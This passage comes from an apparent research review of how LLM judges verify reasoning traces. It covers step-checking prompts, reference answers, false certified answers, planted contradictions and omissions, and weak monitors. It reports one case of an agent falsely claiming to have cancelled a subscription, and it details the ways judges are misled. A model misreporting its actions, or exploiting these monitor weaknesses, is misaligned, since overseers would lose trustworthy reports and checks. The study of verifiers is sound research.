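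The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote its reasoning before each verdict. Mohammadi varied what the judge saw and its task, then compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from. The table covers 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. It gives the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged.

| The judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
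|---|---|---|
| The request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| The request, reply and all steps | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge couldn't tell correct runs from faulty ones without the steps, because it saw the same text for both. When it was shown the steps and told to check each one, it found every fault. That instruction alone accounted for 0.31 of the difference.

Error recall alone would have hidden the judge's failure in the top row. In an earlier test without the steps, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. After Mohammadi updated the software that ran the model, those rates fell to 20–26%, and the judge still couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones.

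The other 100 faults changed the reply, so they are closer to ordinary wrong answers. For these faults, showing the judge the steps improved the difference in flag rates by only 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.16. In one case, the agent falsely claimed to have cancelled a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found no problem with them and accepted the run with a confidence of 0.92, although no step mentioned a subscription.

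Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests itself, and simple rules found faults in how it handled 13 of them. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of those 13 and 18 of the other 47. The judge that saw the steps and was told to check them flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. Balanced accuracy was about 0.73 without the steps and 0.69 with them. The test was small, the judges' instructions also differed, and the rules couldn't detect two types of fault.

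Other agent tests show that judges can misread a list of actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that appeared to have finished a task but hadn't. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a sequence of software calls, GPT-4o's best AUROC was 0.54, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, worse than guessing. The judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences as a sign of success even when none of the calls had changed anything.

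Hiding the reasoning may matter less when a judge compares the quality of two responses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated such a comparison without the thinking traces and reached broadly the same conclusions. But the judge chose the response it preferred, and overall win rates can stay the same even if many individual verdicts change.

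## Experiments that change what else the judge is told

Testing a judge with the trace shown and hidden measures how much the reasoning helps or hurts it. Other experiments keep the trace the same and add or remove one other piece of information, such as the right answer. If the judge's verdicts on the same traces then change consistently, it must have been relying on that information.

Tests of judges often supply the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues used their 237 physics traces to examine whether this makes judges better at checking the reasoning or just lets them compare conclusions.

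### How the physics experiment worked

Yeadon and colleagues selected the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that had an exact answer, needed no image and took several steps of physical reasoning. They examined 99 questions closely and judged the benchmark's own answer to be wrong or physically defective for 16 of them. They set some questions aside for a pilot study and dropped others as ill-posed, which left 79. They corrected the benchmark's answer for 14 of these.

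GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 79 questions. Physicists labelled 174 of the reasoning traces. In a separate debate between models, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every trace, GPT-5.5 argued against those labels, and Opus 4.8 replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the traces independently, and Opus 4.8 gave a final verdict after seeing all of this. Where the physicists and the models disagreed, the lead author chose between their labels without knowing which side had proposed which. The lead author settled the labels of 42 traces this way, including 16 of the 24 that reached a right answer through flawed reasoning.

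Eight models then judged the traces. Whenever they saw the whole trace, they had to say whether it contained an error, name the first faulty step, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Condition | What the judge sees besides the question and the trace |
|---|---|
| No reference answer | Nothing |
| Unverified answer | The right answer, with a warning that it may be wrong |
| Certified answer | The right answer, described as known to be correct |
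| Revision | Its own first verdict, then the certified answer |
| Reconsideration | Its own first verdict and an invitation to change it |
| One step at a time | Nothing, and the later steps of the trace are hidden |

The prompt for the certified answer included a warning to judges that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. Models often change a verdict just because someone asks them again, so the reconsideration condition is a control for the revision condition.

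### Judging without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, the judges' average balanced accuracy was 0.637. This measures how well they detected flawed reasoning, not wrong answers.

| Judge | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Balanced accuracy | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.528 | 0.514 |
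| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Fable 5 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.844 | 0.901 |

Three of the judges did barely better than chance, even though they were given the full numbered solution. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5 did well. The gap may be partly due to the prompt, not just the judges' skill at following physics. The prompt asked for only a short structured reply, with the verdict before the reason, so a judge with no separate thinking stage had to decide before writing any reasoning.

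By a rough estimate from the published averages, the judges flagged about 65% of the wrong answers and 37% of the right ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.64. The two best judges, Gemini and Fable 5, flagged 84% and 83% of the wrong answers, measured on nearly the full set.

Every judge had the reasoning trace, so these results don't show whether it helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the generators, so it can solve many of these questions itself and might have caught many of the wrong answers from the question and the answer alone.

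### What the right answer added

Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 with no reference answer to 0.712 with an unverified one and 0.796 with a certified one. The judges flagged more of the flawed traces (84%, up from 62%) and fewer of the sound ones. This looks like a large improvement in checking reasoning.

The hypothetical checker described earlier, which compares conclusions without reading the reasoning, would still have done better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

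Splitting the traces by type shows where the improvement came from. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Type of trace | Number | Share flagged, no reference answer | Share flagged, certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | 83 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 24 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 130 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

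The certified answer helped the judges a great deal when it exposed a wrong conclusion, but it didn't help them find flawed reasoning behind a right answer. There are only 24 traces of the second kind, so the fall from 0.52 to 0.44 could be chance (95% interval for the change: −0.196 to +0.030). A benefit as large as the one for wrong answers is still very unlikely.

One of the 24 traces answered a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes three quantities, including whether the last one goes up or down. The generator wrote "down" because it reasoned that an amplitude would fall. The last quantity was a resonance frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass. If a judge is given the correct answer, "down", the generator's answer matches it, so the judge can detect the mistake only by checking the explanation.

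When judges were given the certified answer, weak ones looked almost as good as strong ones. Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although their balanced accuracies without the certified answer were 0.528 and 0.844. On traces with right answers, where comparing the trace's conclusion with the certified answer doesn't help, the judges' average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

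The revision condition gave the same result for judges that had already given a verdict. Once they saw the certified answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer traces they had passed. They also correctly withdrew 41% of their earlier flags on sound traces and wrongly withdrew 19% of those on flawed traces with right answers. Both withdrawal figures are net of the withdrawals that happened when judges were merely asked to reconsider.

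Seeing the right answer did help judges find the faulty step. They named the exact first error in 26% of flawed traces without the answer and 38% with it. Part of this gain comes from flagging more traces, but there is still a gain after correcting for lucky guesses. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, having the answer raised the figure from 38% to 63%.

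Knowing the answer also led the judges to flag later steps. They named a step after the true first error in 21% of flawed traces when they weren't given the answer and 35% when they were. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the judges may have worked backwards from the conclusion. In the bakery problem, a judge told that the answer is 30 can see at once that "60 rolls left" in step 3 is wrong and might stop there, though the first error is in step 2.

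*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) also found that giving models the correct answer did not consistently improve their performance on PRMBench, a test of finding faulty steps. In some cases they did worse. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's F1 on one part of the test fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

### Certifying a wrong answer

The split by type compares different traces, and wrong-answer traces might be easier to judge for other reasons. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each trace fixed and changed the answer they certified. They used seven of the judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider doesn't let users turn off the randomness in its output.

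Suppose a judge reads the bakery trace that ends in 60. One version of the prompt lists the correct answer as 30, and the other wrongly lists it as 60. The error in the trace is the same, so a judge that checks the steps should flag it both times.

Across 82 traces with wrong answers, telling the judge that the trace's own answer was correct cut the share flagged by 66 percentage points compared with giving it the true answer. The share was also 39 points lower than with no reference answer, so the false information did more than remove the help of the true answer. The table shows three of the judges, with the middle column calculated from the published differences.

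| Judge | Wrong answers flagged, no reference answer | True answer certified | Trace's own wrong answer certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Fable 5 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

When given the false certificate, even the two strongest judges each caught fewer wrong answers than Qwen-2.5-72B did with no reference answer.

The lost flags included correct identifications of the error, not just vague suspicions about the final answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no reference answer had named exactly the right faulty step. Judges passed 98 of these traces (55%) when the false answer was certified, which made the conclusion appear right, but only 2 when the true answer was certified.

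The reverse test used 50 sound traces. For each, the prompt certified a wrong answer that another generator had given to the same question. The share of traces flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the trace instead of the conclusion. In the bakery problem, this would be like telling the judge that the answer is 60 and having it find a mistake in a correct calculation of 30. A complaint about a specific step is therefore not good evidence that a judge found the problem by reading.

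Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that some reliance on the certified answer is reasonable. Of their 237 traces, 45% contain an error, but only 16% of the traces with right answers do. A judge that trusts the certified answer should therefore be less suspicious of a trace that reaches it. But it should still count any error it can point to, because a right answer doesn't make a false step correct.

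False certificates also occur by accident. The reference answers to 16 of the 99 questions are defective, so a generator will sometimes reproduce the benchmark's mistake, and the judge will then see a wrong answer that appears certified. The experiment measures how badly judges do in such cases, but not how often they occur in practice.

A judge that checks an answer for a real user usually has no reference answer, so published scores from judges that had one overstate how well it will do, by an amount that depends on the task. In this experiment, giving the judge the right answer raised its balanced accuracy at detecting wrong answers from about 0.64 to about 0.84.

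### Judging one step at a time

In the last condition, judges saw the trace only up to the current step and had to say whether that step introduced the first error. They couldn't see the argument's conclusion until the last step. If they flagged any step, the trace counted as flagged.

The judges did slightly worse this way than with the whole trace and no reference answer. Average balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the judges identified the exact first error in 20% of flawed traces instead of 26%. This fits the idea that judges use the final answer even when nobody has confirmed it is correct, since a strange answer can prompt them to look back for its cause.

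Another, simpler explanation is that each extra verdict adds a chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of sound steps would flag 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%, of sound solutions with 12 steps. This affected the weaker judges most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the sound traces, while Fable 5 flagged only 3%. Judging step by step also prevents a judge from using later steps to interpret earlier ones. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat the result as a sign that monitoring during generation is harder, not as a measure of how much the conclusion helps the judge.

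### Hiding the question

An experiment can also show or hide the question. Algaba, Carlon and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?*, which used an "observability ladder" where readers see more and more of a model's output and predict whether its answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues report that the value of summaries and traces in this evaluation depended on the reader's strength and on whether it could see the question.

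The bakery problem suggests why both would matter. A strong reader that sees the question can work out that the answer is 30 and reject 60, so the trace adds little. A reader that sees only "60" can't tell what the number refers to. From the trace, it can learn about the 15 trays of 12 rolls and the morning sales, which is enough to reconstruct most of the problem.

The trace can't fully replace the question, though. Suppose the generator had misread the problem and started with 15 trays of 10 rolls. Every later step could follow correctly, and a reader without the question couldn't detect the mistake.

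A weak reader may get less from the trace because it can't follow the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) use the term "weak-to-strong legibility" for how usable a trace is to weaker models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They expect it to matter for oversight because developers with limited budgets may rely on weak monitors.

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), readers of reasoning traces answered questions themselves instead of judging someone else's answers. As a baseline, they also answered from the question alone. All three readers were right without the trace in 6,597 of about 15,000 cases. After reading the full trace, each reader got about 4% of those cases wrong. A judge that can answer the question correctly on its own doesn't need the trace to catch a wrong answer, and the trace can only mislead it.

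### How question difficulty inflates the results

A verifier that merely recognises hard questions can score surprisingly well. Suppose a generator answers 50 easy questions and gets 45 right, then answers 50 hard ones and gets 15 right. A verifier flags every answer to a hard question and accepts every answer to an easy one, without looking at any of the answers. It flags 35 of the 40 wrong answers and 15 of the 60 right ones:

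balanced accuracy = (0.875 + 1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.81.

This would beat most of the physics judges. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the verifier could only guess which was wrong.

Difficulty distorts the measured value of the trace most when the question is hidden. Only the reader with the trace can then tell easy questions from hard ones, because the trace reveals the subject and how long the generator had trouble with the question. The score could rise from 0.50 to 0.81 without the reader checking any steps. If both readers see the question, most of this advantage disappears, although the trace can still show that the question was hard for this particular generator.

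*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's hidden states during early reasoning can add little to a predictor that already has information from the question. The study used a looped language model, which runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, and predicted from its hidden states whether its eventual answer would be right. In one test on 599 questions, the baseline predictor used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning was written, and the probabilities the model gave to the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Adding the hidden states from those 48 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, a gain of only 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089).

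That test used hidden states and only the beginning of the reasoning, so the number doesn't apply to judges that read whole traces. The problem of question difficulty still applies to them. Xi and colleagues' probe did much worse when they compared only answers to the same question.

Yeadon and colleagues say they kept each trace fixed because of this problem. A judge sees the same question in every condition, so difficulty can't explain why its verdict changes. But difficulty can still affect the level of a score, and some of the 0.637 without a reference answer may come from judges being more suspicious of solutions to harder questions.

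### Removing the final answer from the trace

An experimenter can also show the judge the reasoning and hide the answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, did this to study how judges' mistakes distort estimates of a model's accuracy. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and a program deleted the letter of the final answer from each response. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the question and the remaining text, worked through the problem in writing, and then judged whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

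The table converts the published rates into the measures used so far. A wrong answer counts as caught if the judge rejected the reasoning behind it.

| Subject and generator | Error recall, Mistral Large | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Error recall, Gemma 4 31B | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
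| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Engineering, Gemma 3 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Engineering, Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Biology, Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Biology, Qwen 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Law, Gemma 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Law, Qwen 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

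The judges did best on mathematics, where they could check the steps by calculation. In law, Mistral Large missed about two thirds or more of the wrong answers. It accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers there, though only 33% were right. In engineering, Gemma 4 rejected about half of the right answers. Some of these rejections may be fair, because the judges were prompted to reject insufficient reasoning even if the answer that followed was right.

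The judges' errors also depended on the generator. In biology, both judges rejected 25% of Gemma 3's right answers but at most 3% of Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, yet Mistral Large's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Both generators answered the same biology questions, so the difference probably came from how they wrote their reasoning.

The study has no condition in which the judge sees the answer, so it can't show how much hiding the answer changed the verdicts. The answer may also have been poorly hidden, because the program deleted only the letter in the last phrase of the form "the answer is (C)". If the 60 were deleted from the answer box in the bakery problem, step 3 would still contain "which leaves 60", and a judge with the list of options could immediately match that to a letter.

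Fiedler acknowledges that the answer may be obvious from the remaining text, but considers the procedure good enough because the judges were far from perfect at telling right answers from wrong ones. That doesn't follow, because knowing which answer the generator chose doesn't tell a judge whether it is correct. Tu and colleagues' judges saw every answer in full and still made many mistakes.

*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) provides direct evidence that removing the final answer from a model's reasoning seldom hides it. In the experiment, models were given their own finished reasoning without the final answer, and the option to which each model then assigned the highest probability was recorded. This option matched the original answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The models were reading their own reasoning, so a different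 judge might recover the answer slightly less often.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) separated the last line of a trace from the steps before it and had a model answer from each part. Given only the last line, the model did nearly as well as with the whole trace, within 2.0 percentage points. Removing the last line lowered its score by only 2.9 to 8.5 points. The answer evidently appears in both parts, so removing one doesn't remove it.

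Cutting the trace earlier hides more of the answer but also removes reasoning that the judge is supposed to check. Even a trace cut early can point to the answer, and it does so more strongly the longer it is. When Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning on MMLU-Pro and made it answer, it got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, and 76.8% with the full trace. Accuracy was 17.8 points lower with reasoning from a different question than with the model's own reasoning cut at the same length, so the gain came from the content of the trace and not just its length.

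Researchers can easily show a judge only the answer, but showing it only the reasoning is very hard because a trace nearly always reveals the answer.

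## Experiments that alter the reasoning text

Experimenters can rarely remove the answer from a reasoning trace, but they can leave it unchanged and edit other parts of the text. If the judge's verdict then changes by more than its usual random variation, the edit caused the change, and the type of edit shows what the judge responds to.

Take a sound version of the bakery trace, which ends in the right answer of 30.

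| Edit | If the judge now rejects 30, it responds to |
|---|---|
| Change step 1 to say that 15 trays of 12 make 190, and leave the rest | Errors in the steps |
| Insert a true sentence about the Pacific Ocean | Coherence or relevance |
| Add "perhaps" and "possibly" to every step | Tone |
| Replace the steps with "I considered the problem carefully" | The presence of an argument |

The answer is right in every row, so a judge that checks only the answer should accept it each time. The last row resembles the generic text that Cai and colleagues used as a control.

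Style may affect judges' verdicts. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, showed judges two worked solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. Simple classifiers that used only word choice or patterns of parts of speech predicted 69% to 76% of four judges' decisions. When only the weaker of two models had the right answer, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. These are only correlations. Right and wrong solutions may differ in wording, and a judge that usually gives the same verdict is easy to predict anyway. Experiments that edit a trace avoid both problems.

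### True but irrelevant sentences

Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of common knowledge at either the start or the end of Qwen3-8B's traces for Natural Questions, and the answer stayed the same. The sentences covered the length of the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. In other versions, some or all of the sentences were false, such as one that gave the Earth's orbit as 100 days.

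The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right.

| Judge | No trace | Original trace | True sentences at start | True sentences at end | False sentences at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% |
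| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The original trace raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 63% to 91%, but adding four irrelevant sentences at the start lowered it to 61%. Apparently, a trace must be coherent to make this judge accept more answers. Llama3-8B's acceptance rate barely changed with any of the edits, so it may respond mostly to the presence of reasoning.

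For every judge, the true sentences had a larger effect at the start than at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to how people read, in that readers who find a problem early doubt everything after it, but those who find one late still trust the earlier steps.

Making the sentences false had less consistent effects. Making them false at the start of the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by another 13 points but raised GPT-4o's by 5. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers when one sentence was false, 8.6% with two, 7.8% with three and 23.4% with all four. The published lists for three and four false sentences seem to be swapped, but the acceptance rate doesn't fall steadily in either order.

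Tu and colleagues describe the true sentences as a test of fluency, but each sentence is fluent on its own. The edit disrupts the flow of the argument, lengthens the trace and changes the subject abruptly. Inserting four relevant sentences of the same length would have helped separate these effects.

### Accepting fewer answers is not the same as catching more errors

When GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, it probably accepted fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected most of the right ones. Right answers made up 44.8% of the total. Even if every answer GPT-4o accepted was right, the right answers it rejected made up at least 26.4% of the total, which gives a false-alarm rate of at least 0.59.

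Based on the acceptance rate alone, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 0.33, if all the accepted answers were wrong, to 0.71, if they were all right. Tu and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o got better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

DeepSeek-V3.1's result is clearer. Adding four true sentences about geography and anatomy to the start of the answers made it useless as a judge. It accepted only 1% of these answers, which puts its balanced accuracy between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as guessing.

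In this experiment, the generator did not write the sudden remark about bones, so a judge that treats the remark as a sign that the generator is malfunctioning is wrong, even though the inference is reasonable.

### Planting contradictions, invented facts and omissions

The irrelevant sentences don't affect the argument. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, damaged the argument itself and tested whether people and models noticed. They used 400 scenarios, each with an image, a short text and a label for whether the behavior was morally acceptable. They made the flawed arguments as follows:

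1. GPT-4V wrote a step-by-step argument for a verdict. GPT-5.2 and two human annotators checked that it had no errors.
2. A model rated how much the verdict depended on each sentence, and the procedure selected an important one.
3. For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny its main claim, so that it clashed with an earlier one. For an invented fact, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the text. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed the transition between its neighbors.
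4. A model checked that the new argument had the intended error and no other.

In a sample of 120 edited arguments, annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8%.

Each of 800 participants read one argument with its verdict and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Half the verdicts matched the dataset's label (the "right" verdicts below) and half didn't.

| Argument | Flagged by participants, all verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
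|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict made people flag every kind of argument more often, even sound ones, by 17 to 27 points. It hardly improved their ability to tell flawed arguments from sound ones. They flagged arguments with omissions more often than sound arguments, but the gap shrank from 27 points with a right verdict to 21 with a wrong one. For contradictions, the gap grew slightly, from 51 to 55 points. People seem to judge the reasoning partly by its conclusion, as the physics judges did when a false reference answer made a wrong conclusion look right.

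Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged arguments, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. They conclude that a confident tone makes readers less critical. But these rates are too low to cover only the flawed arguments, since participants flagged about 58% of those. The rates are consistent with an average over all arguments, flawed and sound, so some of the drop may come from participants wrongly flagging fewer sound arguments.

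GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did the same task. All six can read images. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the invented facts and 30% to 68% of the omissions.

Park and colleagues then repeated the check five times on each of 50 arguments for each type of error. The verifier caught contradictions in 100% of calls, invented facts in 95.6% and omissions in only 28.4%. It caught 21 of the 50 omissions (42%) at least once. If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of success, it would have caught about 81% at least once. The verifier therefore tends to miss the same omissions each time, and repeating the check adds little.

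### Why omissions are hard to see

Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, an omission gives the reader no specific phrase to object to. If the remaining sentences connect smoothly, the text reads as well as before.

Suppose a generator gives this solution to the bakery problem: "15 trays of 12 rolls make 180. The bakery sells two thirds of them, which is 120. That leaves 60." Every statement is true, but the solution leaves out the afternoon sales, so the answer of 60 is wrong. A verifier that only checks each step against the ones before it would find no error. To catch the omission, it has to go back to the question, list what a solution needs and notice that one item is missing, and by then it has nearly solved the problem itself.

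Readers also fill gaps automatically. People often leave obvious premises out of ordinary arguments, and Park and colleagues suggest that their participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. In some cases the participants may have been right, and the omission would then be harmless.

Telling the judge what to look for helps a lot. The table compares three prompts. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, combines the omission rate with the false-alarm rate.

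| Prompt | Sound arguments flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented facts caught | Balanced accuracy, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if there is any factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.56 |
| Defines the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 0.80 |
| Also asks for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 0.70 |

Defining the error types more than doubled the share of omissions caught without adding false alarms. The low detection rates in the main tests, which used the general question, therefore reflect the prompt as well as the models' ability. When asked specifically about missing premises, the judge wrongly flagged half of the sound arguments, because almost any argument leaves some premises unstated.

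Park and colleagues also looked for these errors in unedited arguments from the six models, and report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. Omissions would then be the most common error as well as the hardest to see, but the estimate is unreliable. GPT-5.2 did the labelling, and in a smaller check the same labelling method found an error of any type in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own arguments. The prompt that defines the error types flags 20% of arguments known to be sound, so most of that 23% could be false alarms.

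These tests measure how well a checker detects bad reasoning rather than wrong answers, because deleting a sentence from an argument for the right verdict can damage the argument but doesn't change the verdict.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

A verifier that uses an error in the trace as evidence against the answer must also judge whether the answer depends on that error. In the physics traces, most errors in solutions with right answers had no effect on the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text of a trace shows which steps affect the answer.

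They measured a step's importance by resampling. They cut a trace just before the step, had the generator finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The importance of step t is

A(t) = (share reaching the original answer after step t) − (share reaching it before step t).

In one solution to a geometry problem, the generator twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in almost the same words. The first remark didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second led the generator to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

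Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems with its long-reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. With the mode on, the share was even lower.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.02, because about 2% of the steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score well below 1, because 50 samples give only a rough estimate of a step's importance. Du and colleagues estimated this ceiling by using half of the samples to predict the labels computed from the other half. The best prompted judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling on problems from the main test set and about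 a sixth on a separate set.

Training helped mainly on solutions with wrong answers. On the main test set, trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on these, about half the ceiling of 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right answers, where the ceiling was between 0.51 and 0.64. Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, so a model can score well by pointing to the end. Du and colleagues think this small generator often makes up a wrong answer at the last step instead of working towards it. Checking the earlier steps of such a solution may reveal nothing wrong.

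Importance in this sense is different from correctness. If the generator always makes the slip in step 2 of the bakery trace, resampling from before or after the step gives 60 equally often, so A(2) is zero. The slip still causes the wrong answer, and a verifier could find it by checking the arithmetic against the question. The low scores suggest that a judge can't easily tell from the text alone how much a step influenced what the generator did next, but they don't show that judges can't find errors.

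### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be unlike the ones generators make, which is an obvious objection to editing experiments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that natural traces contain subtler and more mixed errors than the ones they planted.

Suppose an experimenter edits the sound trace for the bakery problem so that step 2 gives 120 rolls left. Step 3 still reads "half of 60 is 30", which contradicts step 2, so a reader can spot the error without looking at the question. When the generator makes the same mistake itself, it continues from 120 and gets 60, so the later steps don't contradict step 2. A verifier that catches every planted contradiction might therefore miss many natural errors.

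Mohammadi's test of customer-support agents gives some evidence of such a gap. The judge told to check each step found every planted fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged fewer than half of a real agent's faulty runs. However, the two tests involved different kinds of fault, and the second test was small.

The best argument for planting errors is that natural traces differ in too many ways at once. A trace with a wrong answer usually comes from a harder question and may also be longer and more hesitant, so any of these could be why a judge rejects it. An edit changes one thing and leaves the question and the answer the same. The experimenter also knows what the error is and where it is, whereas the physicists and the debating models in Yeadon and colleagues' study often disagreed about where a natural error began.

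It is hard to isolate a cause without this kind of control, as a study of people shows. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of a law-school entrance exam, with help from an AI that got five of them right. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full trace. The summaries increased trust but didn't improve performance, and the people who saw full traces did worse than those who saw only answers. All three groups overestimated how well they had done, and the group with full traces did so the most.

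The comparison for summaries is fair because GPT-5 supplied the answers in both conditions. The full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and participants had to press a button to see its answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but participants' worse performance with full traces could still be due to the button or to how gpt-oss-20b writes. Fixing the hypotheses in advance through preregistration doesn't rule out either explanation.

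Planted errors are therefore more useful than natural ones for finding out what a verifier responds to, but less useful for estimating how many errors it will catch in use. An experimenter could get some of both advantages by planting an error and letting the generator continue from it, as Du and colleagues did from unedited steps. The later steps would build on the error as they do in natural traces, and the experimenter would still know where it began. Some continuations would correct the error and reach the right answer, so the verifier would also have to distinguish errors that led to a wrong answer from errors that didn't.

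## Benchmarks that vary the task, the generator and the verifier

Most of the experiments so far used only a few kinds of question. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on 12 benchmarks to measure how the problem, the generator and the verifier each affect verification. The verifiers always read the whole solution, never the answer alone. But the study also measured how often each verifier could solve the problems itself, which allows a rough estimate of how well it could have checked answers without the reasoning.

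The problems fall into three groups:

- **Mathematics.** 2,347 problems from eight datasets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME.
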